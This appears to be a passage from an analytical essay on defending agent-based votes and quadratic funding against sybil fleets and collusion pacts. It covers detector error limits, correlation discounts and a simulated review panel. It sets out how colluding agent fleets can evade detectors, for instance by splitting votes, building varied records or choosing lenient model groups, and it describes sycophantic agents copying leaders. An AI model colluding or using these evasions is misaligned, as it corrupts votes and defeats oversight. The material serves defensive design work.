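Sybils, meanwhile, can stay below the threshold by ranking each other in the top half in 61 per cent of rounds, which gives them almost 10 percentage points more support than chance would, without a penalty. *Fortytwo* reports simulations in which sybil attacks were never profitable once λ exceeded 10, as long as entry tests cost far more than running the agents. But the formula for the attacker's revenue leaves out the threshold and penalises all support. With that formula and λ = 10, two sybils that supported each other only as often as chance predicts would keep 0.6 per cent of their rewards, whereas under the rule with a threshold they would keep everything. The simulations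 therefore don't establish how well the threshold rule works.

Mutual support among people is also hard to interpret. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) found that project teams on Gitcoin got back at least 20 per cent of the contributions they made to other teams' projects. Some teams may have traded favours, while others may have liked each other's work.

### Quadratic funding, pair by pair

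Gitcoin distributes money by quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed quadratic funding in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*. People donate to projects, and a sponsor's matching pool adds a subsidy. To find a project's total funding, one adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the sum. Three donations of $9 give (3 + 3 + 3)² = $81, of which $27 comes from the donors and $54 from the pool.

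Pasquini shows that the subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. A pair that gives amounts a and b adds 2√(ab) to it. The three donors form three pairs, each worth 2 × √(9 × 9) = $18, so the total is again $54. A single donor who gave the whole $27 would form no pairs and receive no subsidy.

The rule produces the best level of funding if donors are selfish and act alone. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that it overspends whenever some donors also care about what others gain from the project. When the pool is limited, the excess takes money from other projects. They point out that a sybil can be thought of as a donor with very strong sympathy for its creator, so the rule overfunds a fraud for the same reason it overfunds a project backed by honest fans.

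If two accomplices each put $10,000 into a fake project, they get their money back plus a $20,000 subsidy from an uncapped pool. The subsidy grows in proportion to their deposits.

In 2019 Vitalik Buterin proposed a remedy in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. His rule multiplies each pair's subsidy by

M / (M + the pair's total overlap),

where M is a constant that the organiser chooses. The overlap is the sum of √(ab) over all the projects that both donors support. With M = 10, two people who each give $10 to one project have an overlap of 10. The factor is 10/20 = 0.5, and their subsidy falls from $20 to $10. The accomplices with $10,000 each have an overlap of 10,000, so their subsidy falls from $20,000 to just under $20.

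A pair's subsidy stays below 2M however much the pair donates. Spreading the money over several projects makes no difference, because two donors who both give $1 to each of ten projects have the same overlap as if they both gave $10 to one.

The limit applies to each pair of accounts, though, so a group of k accomplices can extract up to k(k − 1)M. With M = 10, that is $8,700 for 30 accounts and $35,400 for 60. The rule therefore works much better against a few rich conspirators than against someone who can create many accounts cheaply.

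Honest donors with the same priorities lose money as well. In the discussion below *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a reader asked about people who independently support every climate project. Buterin conceded that his rule disadvantages strong shared preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does. He argued that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have other ways to raise money together, such as social pressure or local taxes. That argument has some force for a subsidy, which is a bonus on top of what people give, but it is much weaker for a vote, because a group cannot make up for lost votes by organising better.

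Another reader pointed out that two conspirators could get around the rule by supporting different projects and each persuading outsiders to donate to their own project. The conspirators' donations would then not overlap, and the outsiders' donations would attract the subsidy. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a real public good from a fake one that had fooled the same number of people.

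The discount can also be applied to quadratic voting, because a project's vote total is the square root of its quadratic funding. Miller, Weyl and Kanich suggest calculating the discounted funding first and then taking its square root. This reduces the gain from a pact that Yu and colleagues described, in which two Optimism badgeholders with T tokens each split them between their two favourite projects and gain 41 per cent more votes. Their overlap is T. If the organiser sets M equal to T, the discount factor is one half and the gain falls to 22 per cent. If M is a ninth of T, the gain is about 5 per cent.

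### Discounting groups

Cluster match looks at groups instead of pairs. It first adds up the donations within each group, then takes one square root per group. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* describes this as putting donors "under the same square root". The effect on four donors who each give $9 depends on how the rule groups them:

| Grouping | Total funding | From the pool |
|---|---|---|
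| Four separate donors | $144 | $108 |
| Two groups of two | $72 | $36 |
| One group of four | $36 | $0 |

If a controller's accounts all fall into one group, it gains nothing by adding more, which is an advantage over the pairwise rule. But the groups are hard to draw. Gitcoin experimented with grouping donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects. Miller, Weyl and Kanich report that the platform dropped this method because conspirators could defeat it by each giving a large sum to the project they all wanted to promote and a few cents to a different selection of others. Ten other projects allow 1,024 different selections, so that many accounts could each be in a separate group.

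Another problem is that a donor who belongs to two groups, and whose money counts towards both, can in effect form a pair with themselves and attract a subsidy alone.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, looked for rules that avoid such failures. They argue that natural and planned coordination are mathematically the same, so a rule should give more to projects with diverse support, whatever the reason donors are similar. They wanted the subsidy to have diminishing returns for coordinated groups as well as individuals. In ordinary quadratic funding, a person who quadruples a large donation roughly doubles the subsidy it attracts, but a group that quadruples all its donations quadruples the subsidy.

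Neither the pairwise rule nor cluster match meets that standard. Offset match, which sets funding by solving a system of linear equations, has a different defect. A donation can leave the project's funding unchanged, in which case the donor would have been better off not donating.

They also proposed Eigen Match, which starts from a table showing who has links to whom. The table's eigenvectors are patterns of weights across its members, and some concentrate on tightly connected groups. These patterns could reveal overlapping communities without anyone drawing boundaries between them. Eigen Match is less developed than their main proposal, connection-oriented cluster match.

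Connection-oriented cluster match compares every pair of groups. Its first version took an extra square root of a donation if the donor belonged to the other group or shared any group with one of its members. In theory, this gave the diminishing returns its designers wanted, but Gitcoin's donors had so many connections that the extra root applied to practically every donation. A donation 10,000 times as large as another counts 100 times as much after one root and only 10 times as much after two, so the results were very even. According to Miller, Weyl and Kanich, staff and organisers could not see how, if at all, the rule favoured good projects.

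The second version, which Gitcoin adopted, no longer has the mathematical guarantee. For each pair of groups, it excludes people who belong to both, adds up the donations from each group's remaining members, then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. A project therefore gains a subsidy only if, for at least one pair, remaining members of both groups donate to it.

For lack of better data, Gitcoin treats each project's donors as a group. People who give to several projects belong to several groups, with weights in proportion to the money they gave. Suppose Ann and Ben each donate $10 to a library project:

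- If Ann also gives $10 to a wallet project and Ben gives $10 to a game, the library's subsidy is $10 before scaling to fit the pool. Ordinary quadratic funding would give $20.
- If both also give $10 to the wallet project, the library gets no subsidy, because every group that contains Ann also contains Ben.
- If neither gives to anything else, the library again gets no subsidy.

The token donations that defeated the earlier method no longer help much. If Ann and Ben gave only 10 cents each to their second projects, the library would get about 20 cents.

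But donors with identical tastes also earn nothing for the projects they all favour. Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed an organiser who had seen this happen to people who had followed projects over several rounds and independently reached the same conclusion about which ones delivered. Careful evaluators have good reason to object to a rule that penalises them for agreeing.

In quadratic voting, the rule treats a perfectly uniform group like a single holder spending the group's combined credits. Forty agents that each spend one credit on a proposal normally cast 40 votes in total. If the rule detects no difference between them, that total falls to √40, or about 6.3.

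### How much forty similar agents add

Statistics offers another way to set the discount. Suppose n agents judge the same question, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ. Correlation makes their average judgement less reliable, because errors that they share do not cancel out. If each judgement has variance v, the average has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m independent judgements would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

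m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 40 agents with ρ = 0.5, this is 40/20.5, or about two.

| Average correlation ρ | Effective votes of 40 agents | Effective votes of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 28.8 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million agents count as no more than two. This makes the formula attractive against fleets, since adding more copies of an agent soon adds little weight. But the result is also very sensitive to the estimate of ρ. For 1,000 agents, raising the estimate from 0.01 to 0.1 removes almost nine tenths of their weight.

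On questions of fact, ρ has to measure the correlation between the agents' errors. Using the correlation between their votes instead can discount accurate agents more heavily than inaccurate ones. Suppose 40 agents check entries in a knowledge base, half of which are correct. Each agent is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Their votes have a correlation of 0.64 because the agents are usually right, and the formula would count the 40 agents as 1.5. If they were right only 60 per cent of the time, the correlation would be 0.04 and they would count as 15.6, which would give the less accurate group ten times the weight of the more accurate one.

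This is the same mistake as comparing competent reviewers with random ones. To avoid it, a defender needs questions with known answers to reveal shared errors. *Fortytwo* already gives new nodes such questions as an entry test, and the results could also help estimate how often nodes make the same mistakes.

### Votes as evidence and votes as representation

Even a perfect estimate of ρ does not settle whether to apply the discount. That depends on what the vote is for.

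Sometimes a vote is evidence about a fact, such as whether a piece of code works or a knowledge base entry is accurate. If 40 agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, and 39 of the votes add no information. Discounting those votes then corrects an overcount. It doesn't deprive the agents' principals of anything they were entitled to, because they all want the correct answer.

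In other votes, each ballot represents a different principal's interests. If 40 principals would each have to pay a new fee, there would be 40 separate losses, however strongly their agents' votes against it are correlated.

In the invented vote, the 40 honest agents on one model split 12 to 28. Suppose a defender correctly counts the fleet as one vote, measures a correlation of 0.5 among the 40, and so counts them as about two votes.

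| Treatment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent counts once | 59 | 41 |
| Fleet counts as one | 30 | 41 |
| Fleet counts as one, the 40 count as two | 18.6 | 14.4 |

Reducing the fleet to one vote defeats the proposal, in line with the honest majority. Discounting the 40 as well makes it pass again, so the fleet's controller gets the desired result even though the defender identified every agent in the fleet. The last row may still be the best summary of the evidence if the vote is about whether an entry is accurate, because the 28 votes against from one model amount to only 1.4 independent judgements. But if the vote is about how to spend common money, the discount overrides the majority of principals.

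A reader of *Pairwise coordination subsidies* asked whether a system uses voters "as pain sensors or as decision makers". The reader suggested giving two people less influence the more closely their past votes match, since predictable votes carry little information. The reader answered the climate objection by arguing that a million people demanding action on climate change provide no more information about which action to take than one person does. That is true, but the million also show how many people care, and a vote on whether to act has to count them.

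Many DAO votes depend on both a prediction and a preference. An agent voting on a grant, for example, has to judge whether the project will work and whether its principal would want to pay for it. If the agents of 40 principals share a model, a flaw in that model can distort all 40 votes at once. Reducing the weight of those votes limits the damage to everyone else, but it leaves the 40 principals with even less say. It would be better to tell them about the flaw and let them vote again.

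Another option is to have a panel with a correlation discount estimate whether the project will succeed, and then have the principals' agents vote with equal weight on whether to fund it. Buterin similarly suggested, in the discussion of his pairwise rule, that quadratic voting could collect preferences while a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes) supplied forecasts.

### Discounts compared with exclusion

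To throw out an agent's vote, an administrator should have grounds to believe that the agent is a sybil or has joined a secret pact. A discount doesn't need such grounds, because a formula can apply it to everyone without accusing or investigating anyone. In its account of the 207 suspicious donors, Gitcoin argues that even if they were not bots, they would still be badly out of line with the wider community, and it would be right for the rule to reduce their influence.

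That principle is defensible for sharing out a sponsor's money, but in a vote it would penalise people for being in the minority. Newcomers who register because one proposal affects them look much like those 207 donors, yet they may have the strongest claim to a say on it.

Discounts also do less harm than exclusion when an honest agent is flagged by mistake, because the agent keeps part of its vote. But colluding agents keep part of theirs too. In the invented vote, excluding only 24 of the 30 fleet agents defeated the proposal. Halving the weight of those 24 instead lets it pass by 47 to 41. The discount has to cut their weight below a quarter before the honest majority wins, and an honest agent flagged by mistake would then lose more than three quarters of its vote.

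Discounting correlated votes especially affects minorities with a common interest, because they tend to vote alike. Suppose 20 agents have principals who all depend on one service, and 80 have principals with little in common. If the average correlation is 0.5 within the first group and 0.05 within the second, the groups count as 1.9 and 16.2 effective votes. The smaller group's share of the total falls from 20 per cent to about 11. A united majority can lose even more. If the correlation were 0.5 in both groups, the 80 would count as 1.98 votes and the 20 as 1.90, so a four-to-one lead would nearly disappear.

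A formula that uses only ballots gives a declared coalition no more weight than a hidden fleet of agents. Exempting groups that declare themselves would encourage fleets to pose as coalitions. If the formula instead discounted declared affiliations, voters could avoid the discount by hiding them. Miller, Weyl and Kanich leave open how to get truthful answers when participants choose their own groups.

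One way to treat coalitions and fleets differently is to tie the discount to evidence of separate principals. Buterin suggested replacing the constant M with a value for each pair of accounts, the product of their individual scores. Each score would reflect confidence that the account belongs to a unique person. If well-verified accounts score 5 and unverified ones score 1, then for an overlap of 10, two verified accounts would keep 25/35 of their subsidy (71 per cent), while two unverified ones would keep 1/11 (9 per cent). A coalition of 30 verified principals would then lose much less than a fleet. Among honest participants, those who share a cause but cannot prove who they are, or prefer not to, would lose the most.

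## Why every threshold risks excluding honest agents

A defender who excludes or discounts similar agents has to decide how strong the signs of collusion must be before an agent loses weight. This amounts to a statistical test. The detector assumes that an agent is honest and rejects that assumption when the agent's behaviour crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of a fleet, but it also flags more honest agents.

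### How often a flag is right

Let σ be the share of agents that are sybils, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of all agents, the detector correctly flags a share σd and wrongly flags a share (1 − σ)f. Therefore

precision = σd / (σd + (1 − σ)f).

The same result is easier to use in the form of odds. The odds that a flagged agent is a sybil are

σ/(1 − σ) × d/f.

Before anyone examines an agent, the odds that it is colluding are σ/(1 − σ). A flag multiplies those odds by d/f. In the earlier examples, d is 80 per cent and f is 20 per cent, so a flag raises the odds fourfold, whatever they were to begin with.

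| Sybils' share of agents | Precision of this detector | False-positive rate needed for 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.47% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.22% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.04% |

The last column assumes that the detector still catches 80 per cent of sybils. Where sybils are rare, a detector must be extremely accurate before its flags justify excluding anyone.

Detectors also tend to perform worse on unfamiliar fleets. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish state-backed campaigns on Twitter from legitimate communities, which included academics and members of the US Congress. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 for new activity by campaigns in the training data. The score was only 0.71 for unfamiliar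 campaigns and communities, mainly because of more false positives. Some of their tests used nine legitimate communities for each campaign. If campaigns are rarer than that in practice, precision would be even lower.

### The limit on any detector

A better detector can improve these figures only up to a point, which depends on how differently fleets and honest agents behave. Suppose a detector looks at how closely an agent's votes match those of other agents:

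| Match with other agents | Fleet agents | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 60% | 30% |
| Partial | 30% | 30% |
| Slight | 10% | 40% |

The total variation distance between the two groups is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, which here is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. It is also the largest gap, across all sets of behaviours, between the share of fleet agents and the share of honest agents whose behaviour falls within the set.

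Every detector flags some set of behaviours. Its detection rate is the share of fleet agents in that set, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest agents in it. The gap between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance:

d − f ≤ total variation distance.

At a distance of 0.3, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the fleet must flag at least 60 per cent of honest agents. In the table, flagging both close and partial matches gives exactly these rates. More computing power cannot improve this trade-off without new evidence.

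In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) show that a likelihood-ratio test, which flags behaviour more likely to come from one source than the other, reaches the maximum gap. However, it does not reach that maximum at every threshold. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the limit would permit a detection rate of 35 per cent, but the best detector in the example above catches only 10 per cent of the fleet, by flagging one in six close matches at random.

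Honest agents also differ from one another. Garland (2026) analysed this problem for software that tries to detect AI-written essays, in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Some students naturally write more like a language model than others, and the assessor doesn't know each student's style. Garland applied the limit to each group separately and showed that a group's average false-positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between that group's writing and the AI's.

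In one of Garland's examples, 10 per cent of students write within a distance of 0.05 of the AI. A detector that catches 80 per cent of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75 per cent of those students, and so at least 7.5 per cent of all students. Guaranteeing every student a low false-positive rate limits detection even more. If the rate cannot exceed 1 per cent for any student, and the closest student is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6 per cent of AI essays.

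Open coalitions are in a similar position to those students. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes an extremely coordinated community whose members turned out to be protesting activists. Conversely, *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) points out that a single fake account can mislead people without coordinating with anyone. Even a perfect measure of coordination would therefore confuse activists with a fleet.

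### Two filters on the invented vote

In the invented vote of 100 agents, suppose the fleet runs on the same base model as the 40 honest agents, so a detector confuses those two groups most often. An administrator can choose between a lenient filter and a strict one. The lenient filter flags 90 per cent of the fleet, 40 per cent of the same-model honest agents and 5 per cent of the other honest agents. The strict filter flags 95, 80 and 10 per cent of them. Within each group, an agent's chance of a flag doesn't depend on how it votes. If the administrator excludes every flagged agent, the expected results are:

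| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet agents flagged (of 30) | 27 | 28.5 |
| Same-model honest agents flagged (of 40) | 16 | 32 |
| Other honest agents flagged (of 30) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Precision | 61% | 45% |
| Remaining votes for | 26.35 | 19.2 |
| Remaining votes against | 29.15 | 17.3 |
| Outcome | Fails | Passes |

The strict filter removes more of the fleet, but the proposal the fleet supports still passes. The few fleet agents it misses do not cause this result. Even if the filter had removed all 30, the remaining honest votes would have favoured the proposal by 17.7 to 17.3.

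The strict filter reverses the majority among honest agents because its errors fall mostly on the same-model agents. Those agents oppose the proposal by 28 to 12, a margin of 16 votes, and the other honest agents support it by 17 to 13, a margin of 4. The filter cuts the opposing margin to 3.2 votes but the supporting margin only to 3.6.

The strict filter wrongly flags 35 of the 70 honest agents. If it flagged half of each honest group and still detected the fleet at the same rate, the proposal would fail by 20.5 to 16 instead of passing. The average false-positive rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so it cannot show whether a filter will distort the outcome.

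These are averages over many possible runs. If the flags are also independent of one another, the proposal would still pass in about one run in five with the lenient filter and about two in three with the strict one.

Real detectors can have equally uneven error rates. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of language-model agents and rebuilt a published detector that flags agents whose internal activity differs from the norm. The detector flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 19 per cent of agents with no special instructions. It also flagged 76 per cent of agents that coordinated for an honest purpose, and 85 per cent of agents that received instructions to collude but refused. If honest coordinators made up 5 per cent of honest agents and the rest had no special instructions, the average false-positive rate would be 22 per cent, which would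 hide the much higher rate among coordinators.

### Evidence other than votes

One response is to collect more evidence, such as who pays for an agent, who holds its signing keys and who wrote its instructions. More evidence never reduces the total variation distance, because a detector can always ignore it. It increases the distance only if it helps to separate honest agents from colluding ones that otherwise look alike.

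Suppose the administrator uses the lenient filter only to select agents for a second check, which clears 90 per cent of the honest agents it examines and, mistakenly, 10 per cent of the fleet agents. If the second check's errors are independent of the filter's, 24.3 fleet agents and 1.75 honest agents remain flagged. Precision rises from 61 to 93 per cent, and the proposal fails by 39.8 to 34.1.

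A second check may not be independent of the first. If the 16 same-model agents also share a hosting company with the fleet, a check on hosting may confirm every mistaken flag. Evidence about who controls an agent is more useful because it directly addresses whether the agents have separate principals. But it often has to come from the principals themselves, who need time to supply it before the ballot closes.

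### When pooling votes helps

Waiting for a longer voting record would not protect every honest agent, because some run the fleet's model and show the same sign as often as the fleet does. Suppose the sign appears in 65 per cent of a fleet agent's votes and 35 per cent of a typical honest agent's votes, which again gives a distance of 0.3 for one vote. The detector flags an agent if the sign appears in more than half of its votes. A longer record makes the detector less likely to flag a typical honest agent, but more likely to flag an honest agent that runs the fleet's model.

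| Votes observed | Fleet agents flagged | Typical honest agents flagged | Honest agents resembling the fleet flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| 25 | 94% | 6% | 94% |

Pooling observations works very well for typical honest agents. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent observations accumulate. In their experiments on AI-written text, using two samples instead of one raised a detector's chance of ranking a machine-written example above a human one from 73 to 97 per cent.

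For the honest agents in the last column, pooling raises the chance of being flagged from 65 to 94 per cent, because it strengthens the evidence of a similarity that is real but innocent. As *Distributed Channel Synthesis* (2012) notes, accurate detection is impossible when two hypotheses produce identical distributions. If all 40 same-model agents in the invented vote fell into this column, and the other 30 honest agents were typical, excluding the agents flagged after 25 votes would let the proposal pass by 18.5 to 13.9.

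Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that agents on the same or similar models share blind spots and ways of reasoning, so honest agents' votes can easily stay correlated from one vote to the next. A small difference between honest and colluding agents helps a detector tell them apart only over a very long record. If the same-model agents showed the sign in 60 per cent of their votes instead of 65, the detector would need about 900 votes to match the error rates it gets from 25 votes with typical honest agents. At one vote a day, that would take two and a half years.

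The votes also have to be reasonably independent. Chakraborty and colleagues found that more samples are needed when the samples are dependent. Ten votes on parts of the same budget may reveal little more about an agent than one vote does.

Evidence accumulates much faster from a rare sign that honest agents never show than from a common one that they often show. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula, accurate up to constant factors, for the distance after many independent observations. Suppose fleet agents accidentally sign 30 per cent of their votes with another agent's key, and honest agents never do so. The distance for one vote is 0.3, as before. But after 11 votes, 98 per cent of the fleet has made the mistake at least once, and a detector can flag them without any false positives.

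A detector that needs 25 votes also lets a colluding fleet influence the first 24, and the fleet's controller can replace the agents before their record is long enough to analyse.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Garland recommends measuring a detector's false-positive rate for each group before using it, and setting a separate threshold for each group instead of one for the whole institution. For agent votes, an administrator could recruit unrelated people to run honest test agents on each popular model and count how many are flagged. If none of 300 independently run agents on one model were flagged, the administrator could be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate for such agents was below 1 per cent.

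Test agents are useful only if they behave like the honest agents in the real vote. Mohsin and Rahman set their thresholds so that no more than a chosen share of honest discussions, such as 1 per cent, would trigger an alarm. That guarantee failed when they reworded the agents' prompts. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026), which examined 26 labelled information operations, found that models that attributed less of the similarity between accounts to chance separated coordinated from ordinary accounts better, but were less well calibrated. In real cases, nobody has the labels needed to correct the calibration.

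Even with accurate measurements, protecting one group of honest agents limits how much of the fleet a detector can catch. Suppose the distance between the fleet and the same-model honest agents is 0.5, the smallest value consistent with the lenient filter. If the administrator limits false positives to 5 per cent in each honest group, the detector can catch at most 55 per cent of the fleet. At least 13.5 fleet agents remain, and the proposal passes by about 41 to 39. A supermajority threshold of 59 per cent would still stop the proposal, so a cautious filter may work best alongside a voting rule that tolerates some sybils.

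Setting a separate threshold for each group also gives a controller an incentive to put its agents in the group with the most lenient threshold. If agents on a popular model can be more alike before the detector flags them, the controller will run its fleet on that model.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

The administrator could instead set the threshold by comparing the harm of excluding an honest agent, H, with the harm of leaving a sybil in the vote, L. If p is the probability that an agent is a sybil, exclusion makes sense when pL is greater than (1 − p)H, or

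p > H / (H + L).

If wrongly excluding an honest agent is nine times as harmful as missing a sybil, exclusion is justified only when p, the probability that the agent is a sybil, exceeds 90 per cent. The lenient filter's flags are right 61 per cent of the time, so they would be too weak for exclusion. But if a flag leads only to a request for more information, and a mistaken request does half as much harm as a missed sybil, p need only exceed one third.

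The formula treats each error separately, but the harm also depends on which groups the errors affect. Switching from the lenient filter to the strict one removes another 1.5 fleet votes, but it also cuts the same-model agents' net opposition by 6.4 votes.

The harm H has to include the loss of a principal's right to vote when their honest agent is excluded, even if the exclusion leaves the result unchanged or moves it towards what the honest majority wanted. Excluding honest supporters of the proposal would also help to defeat the fleet, but their principals have as much right to vote as its opponents.

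### How fleets and honest agents adapt

All these calculations treat behaviour as fixed, but a controller who knows that a detector looks for identical votes can make its agents vote differently from one another. In the invented vote, the controller could have had eight of its 30 agents vote against the proposal and still won by 51 to 49. The fleet would then have split 22 to 8, which is nearly as mixed as the 12 to 28 split among the honest agents on the same model.

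This disguise cuts the fleet's net contribution from 30 votes to 14. If a single honest supporter then switched sides, the vote would be tied and the proposal would fail. A detector can therefore weaken a fleet without flagging any of its agents. But the controller can also build up a varied record by having its agents disagree on proposals it doesn't care about, which makes pooling less effective.

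In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured a similar trade-off in academic peer review. Before a conference assigns papers, reviewers bid for the ones they want to review, and colluding reviewers can bid for one another's papers. The researchers planted artificial rings in one set of real bids and one partly synthetic set, then ran several algorithms that look for unusually dense groups.

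When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31 per cent on average. Many honest groups were as dense as smaller or less tightly knit rings, so flagging those rings would have risked flagging honest reviewers too. Colluders who bid on fewer of one another's papers were harder to find but also less successful. Still, in one dataset, undetected rings got their members assigned to review up to 30 per cent of the ring's papers. Jecmen and colleagues concluded that detectors need evidence beyond bids and authorship, such as how well a paper matches a reviewer's past work.

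Honest agents may adapt too, by avoiding legitimate agreement, and this alone can change the result. Even if a detector excluded 24 of the fleet's agents and no honest ones, the proposal would pass by 35 to 34 if seven of its 41 honest opponents did not vote because they feared that voting alike would look suspicious.

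## Simulated votes and review panels under attack

A simulation makes a detector's error rates easy to measure, because the researcher creates the agents and knows which are dishonest. The researcher can also switch off one rule to see what it contributes, or change one assumption to see how much the result depends on it. However, the researcher must choose in advance how alike the honest agents are and how attackers respond to a defence, so a simulation cannot reveal either.

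### A simulated knowledge base

Johnson tested the voting rules of *Deliberative Curation* on 100 simulated agents, which were simple programs and not language models. They judged 1,000 entries, each with a quality score between 0 and 1. An entry counted as good if it scored at least 0.7. Johnson used seven types of agent in two different mixes:

| Type | Behaviour | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
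|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Votes according to the entry's true quality | 40 | 25 |
| Lazy | Approves everything | 15 | 10 |
| Malicious | Manipulates votes strategically | 10 | 20 |
| Broken | Fails from time to time | 10 | 10 |
| Strategic | Exploits the rules selectively | 10 | 15 |
| Sycophant | Copies the voter with the highest reputation | 10 | 10 |
| Adaptive | Builds up trust, then abuses it | 5 | 10 |

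Five reviewers vote +1, 0 or −1 on each entry. The system multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight and adds up the results. It accepts the entry if the total is at least 0.6 and rejects it if the total is −0.3 or less. In the full design an arbiter decides the cases in between, but in the simulation those cases time out.

A reviewer's weight is

w = γr + (1 − γ)t,

where r is the agent's own track record, t is a measure of how far trusted agents have agreed with it, and γ sets the balance between the two. The track record is r = α/(α + β). Both α and β start at 1. A good outcome adds to α and a bad one to β.

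The acceptance threshold applies to a total rather than a share of the votes, so its strictness depends on how many agents vote. If every weight is ½ and nobody abstains, five reviewers have to approve an entry by at least 4 to 1, because 3 to 2 gives only 0.5. With 100 voters, 51 to 49 is enough, because it gives 1.0. Johnson's design lets any established agent join a review, so a threshold that suits panels of five would give little protection in a large vote.

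Johnson ran each version of the rules 30 times and measured the precision of accepted content, meaning the share of accepted entries that were good:

| Rules | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full protocol without commit-reveal voting | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
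| One curator with a high reputation | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Out of every 1,000 accepted entries, 174 were below standard under the full protocol and 209 under majority vote. With more hostile agents, those numbers rose to 193 and 260. Under high adversity, the protocol also accepted more of the good entries, 97 per cent compared with 90 per cent for majority vote.

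Without reputation weights, the protocol's precision is almost the same as that of majority vote, so the weights explain nearly all of its lead. Johnson says the majority vote had the same voting structure as the protocol, so it presumably used sealed votes too. Deliberation, which the simulation treated only as a boost to accuracy, made no significant difference.

### What sealed votes prevent

Commit-reveal voting made the largest difference of any component, adding 8.2 percentage points of precision under moderate adversity and 8.6 under high adversity. In the usual cryptographic version, an agent runs its vote and a random number through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. The agent publishes the fingerprint while voting is open, then publishes the vote and random number after voting closes. Anyone can then recompute the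 fingerprint to check that the vote has not changed. Without the random number, an observer could compute the fingerprints of the three possible votes and see which one matched. A trusted system that withholds all votes until the deadline has the same effect.

For example, suppose five reviewers each have a weight of ½, and three approve a poor entry while two oppose it. The total is 0.5, so the entry fails. If one of the two opponents is a sycophant and can see an approving vote from a reviewer with a high reputation, it switches sides, which raises the total to 1.5, and the entry passes. With ten sycophants among the 100 agents, about four in ten randomly chosen panels would contain at least one.

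Sealed votes prevent this copying without anyone having to identify the sycophants, so no agent's vote loses weight and no agent comes under suspicion. An honest agent loses the chance to learn from an expert's early vote, but it can still read the expert's arguments in the discussion beforehand. However, if an agent announces during that discussion how it will vote, sycophants can still copy it. Johnson suggests having reviewers form their own assessments before they see anyone else's arguments. The simulation did not include an actual discussion, so it could not test this.

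A pact is unaffected because its members agree on their votes before the ballot opens and don't need to watch one another. A fleet is also unaffected because its controller can send all its agents the same instruction.

Sealed votes may still make pacts and fleets easier to detect, because they remove copying as an innocent reason for votes to match. In the earlier detector example, the total variation distance between fleet agents and honest agents was 0.3. If a third of the honest agents' close matches came from copying, and sealed votes turned them into slight matches, the distance would rise to 0.4. Honest agents that match because they share a model would look as suspicious as before.

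The benefit of 8 percentage points depends on the assumption that one agent in ten copies the leader. Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate proposed notes on posts. Sealing the votes made practically no difference, which Johnson attributes to people copying less than language models do and not easily seeing each other's ratings. But the replay could not have shown how sealing changes behaviour, because the raters had already made their choices.

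### Reputation for siding with the winners

Johnson's simulation marks a vote as correct if it agrees with the weighted majority's decision, then reverses 15 per cent of these marks at random to imitate unreliable feedback. Johnson argues that honest agents gain reputation under this rule if they start with most of the voting weight, and acknowledges that the argument is circular.

The invented vote shows how the argument can fail when honest agents disagree with one another. As calculated earlier, it leaves the winners with a score of two thirds and the losers with one third. Suppose these scores serve as voting weights on a similar proposal, and the honest agents hold the same views as before. The 29 honest supporters now have a combined weight of 19.3, and the 41 honest opponents have 13.7, so the proposal passes even if the fleet does not vote. Removing the fleet after the first vote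 would therefore not restore the honest majority.

Longer track records slow this down. If every agent started with ten good and ten bad outcomes, the fleet would have to win five such votes before the honest supporters could outweigh the honest opponents on their own.

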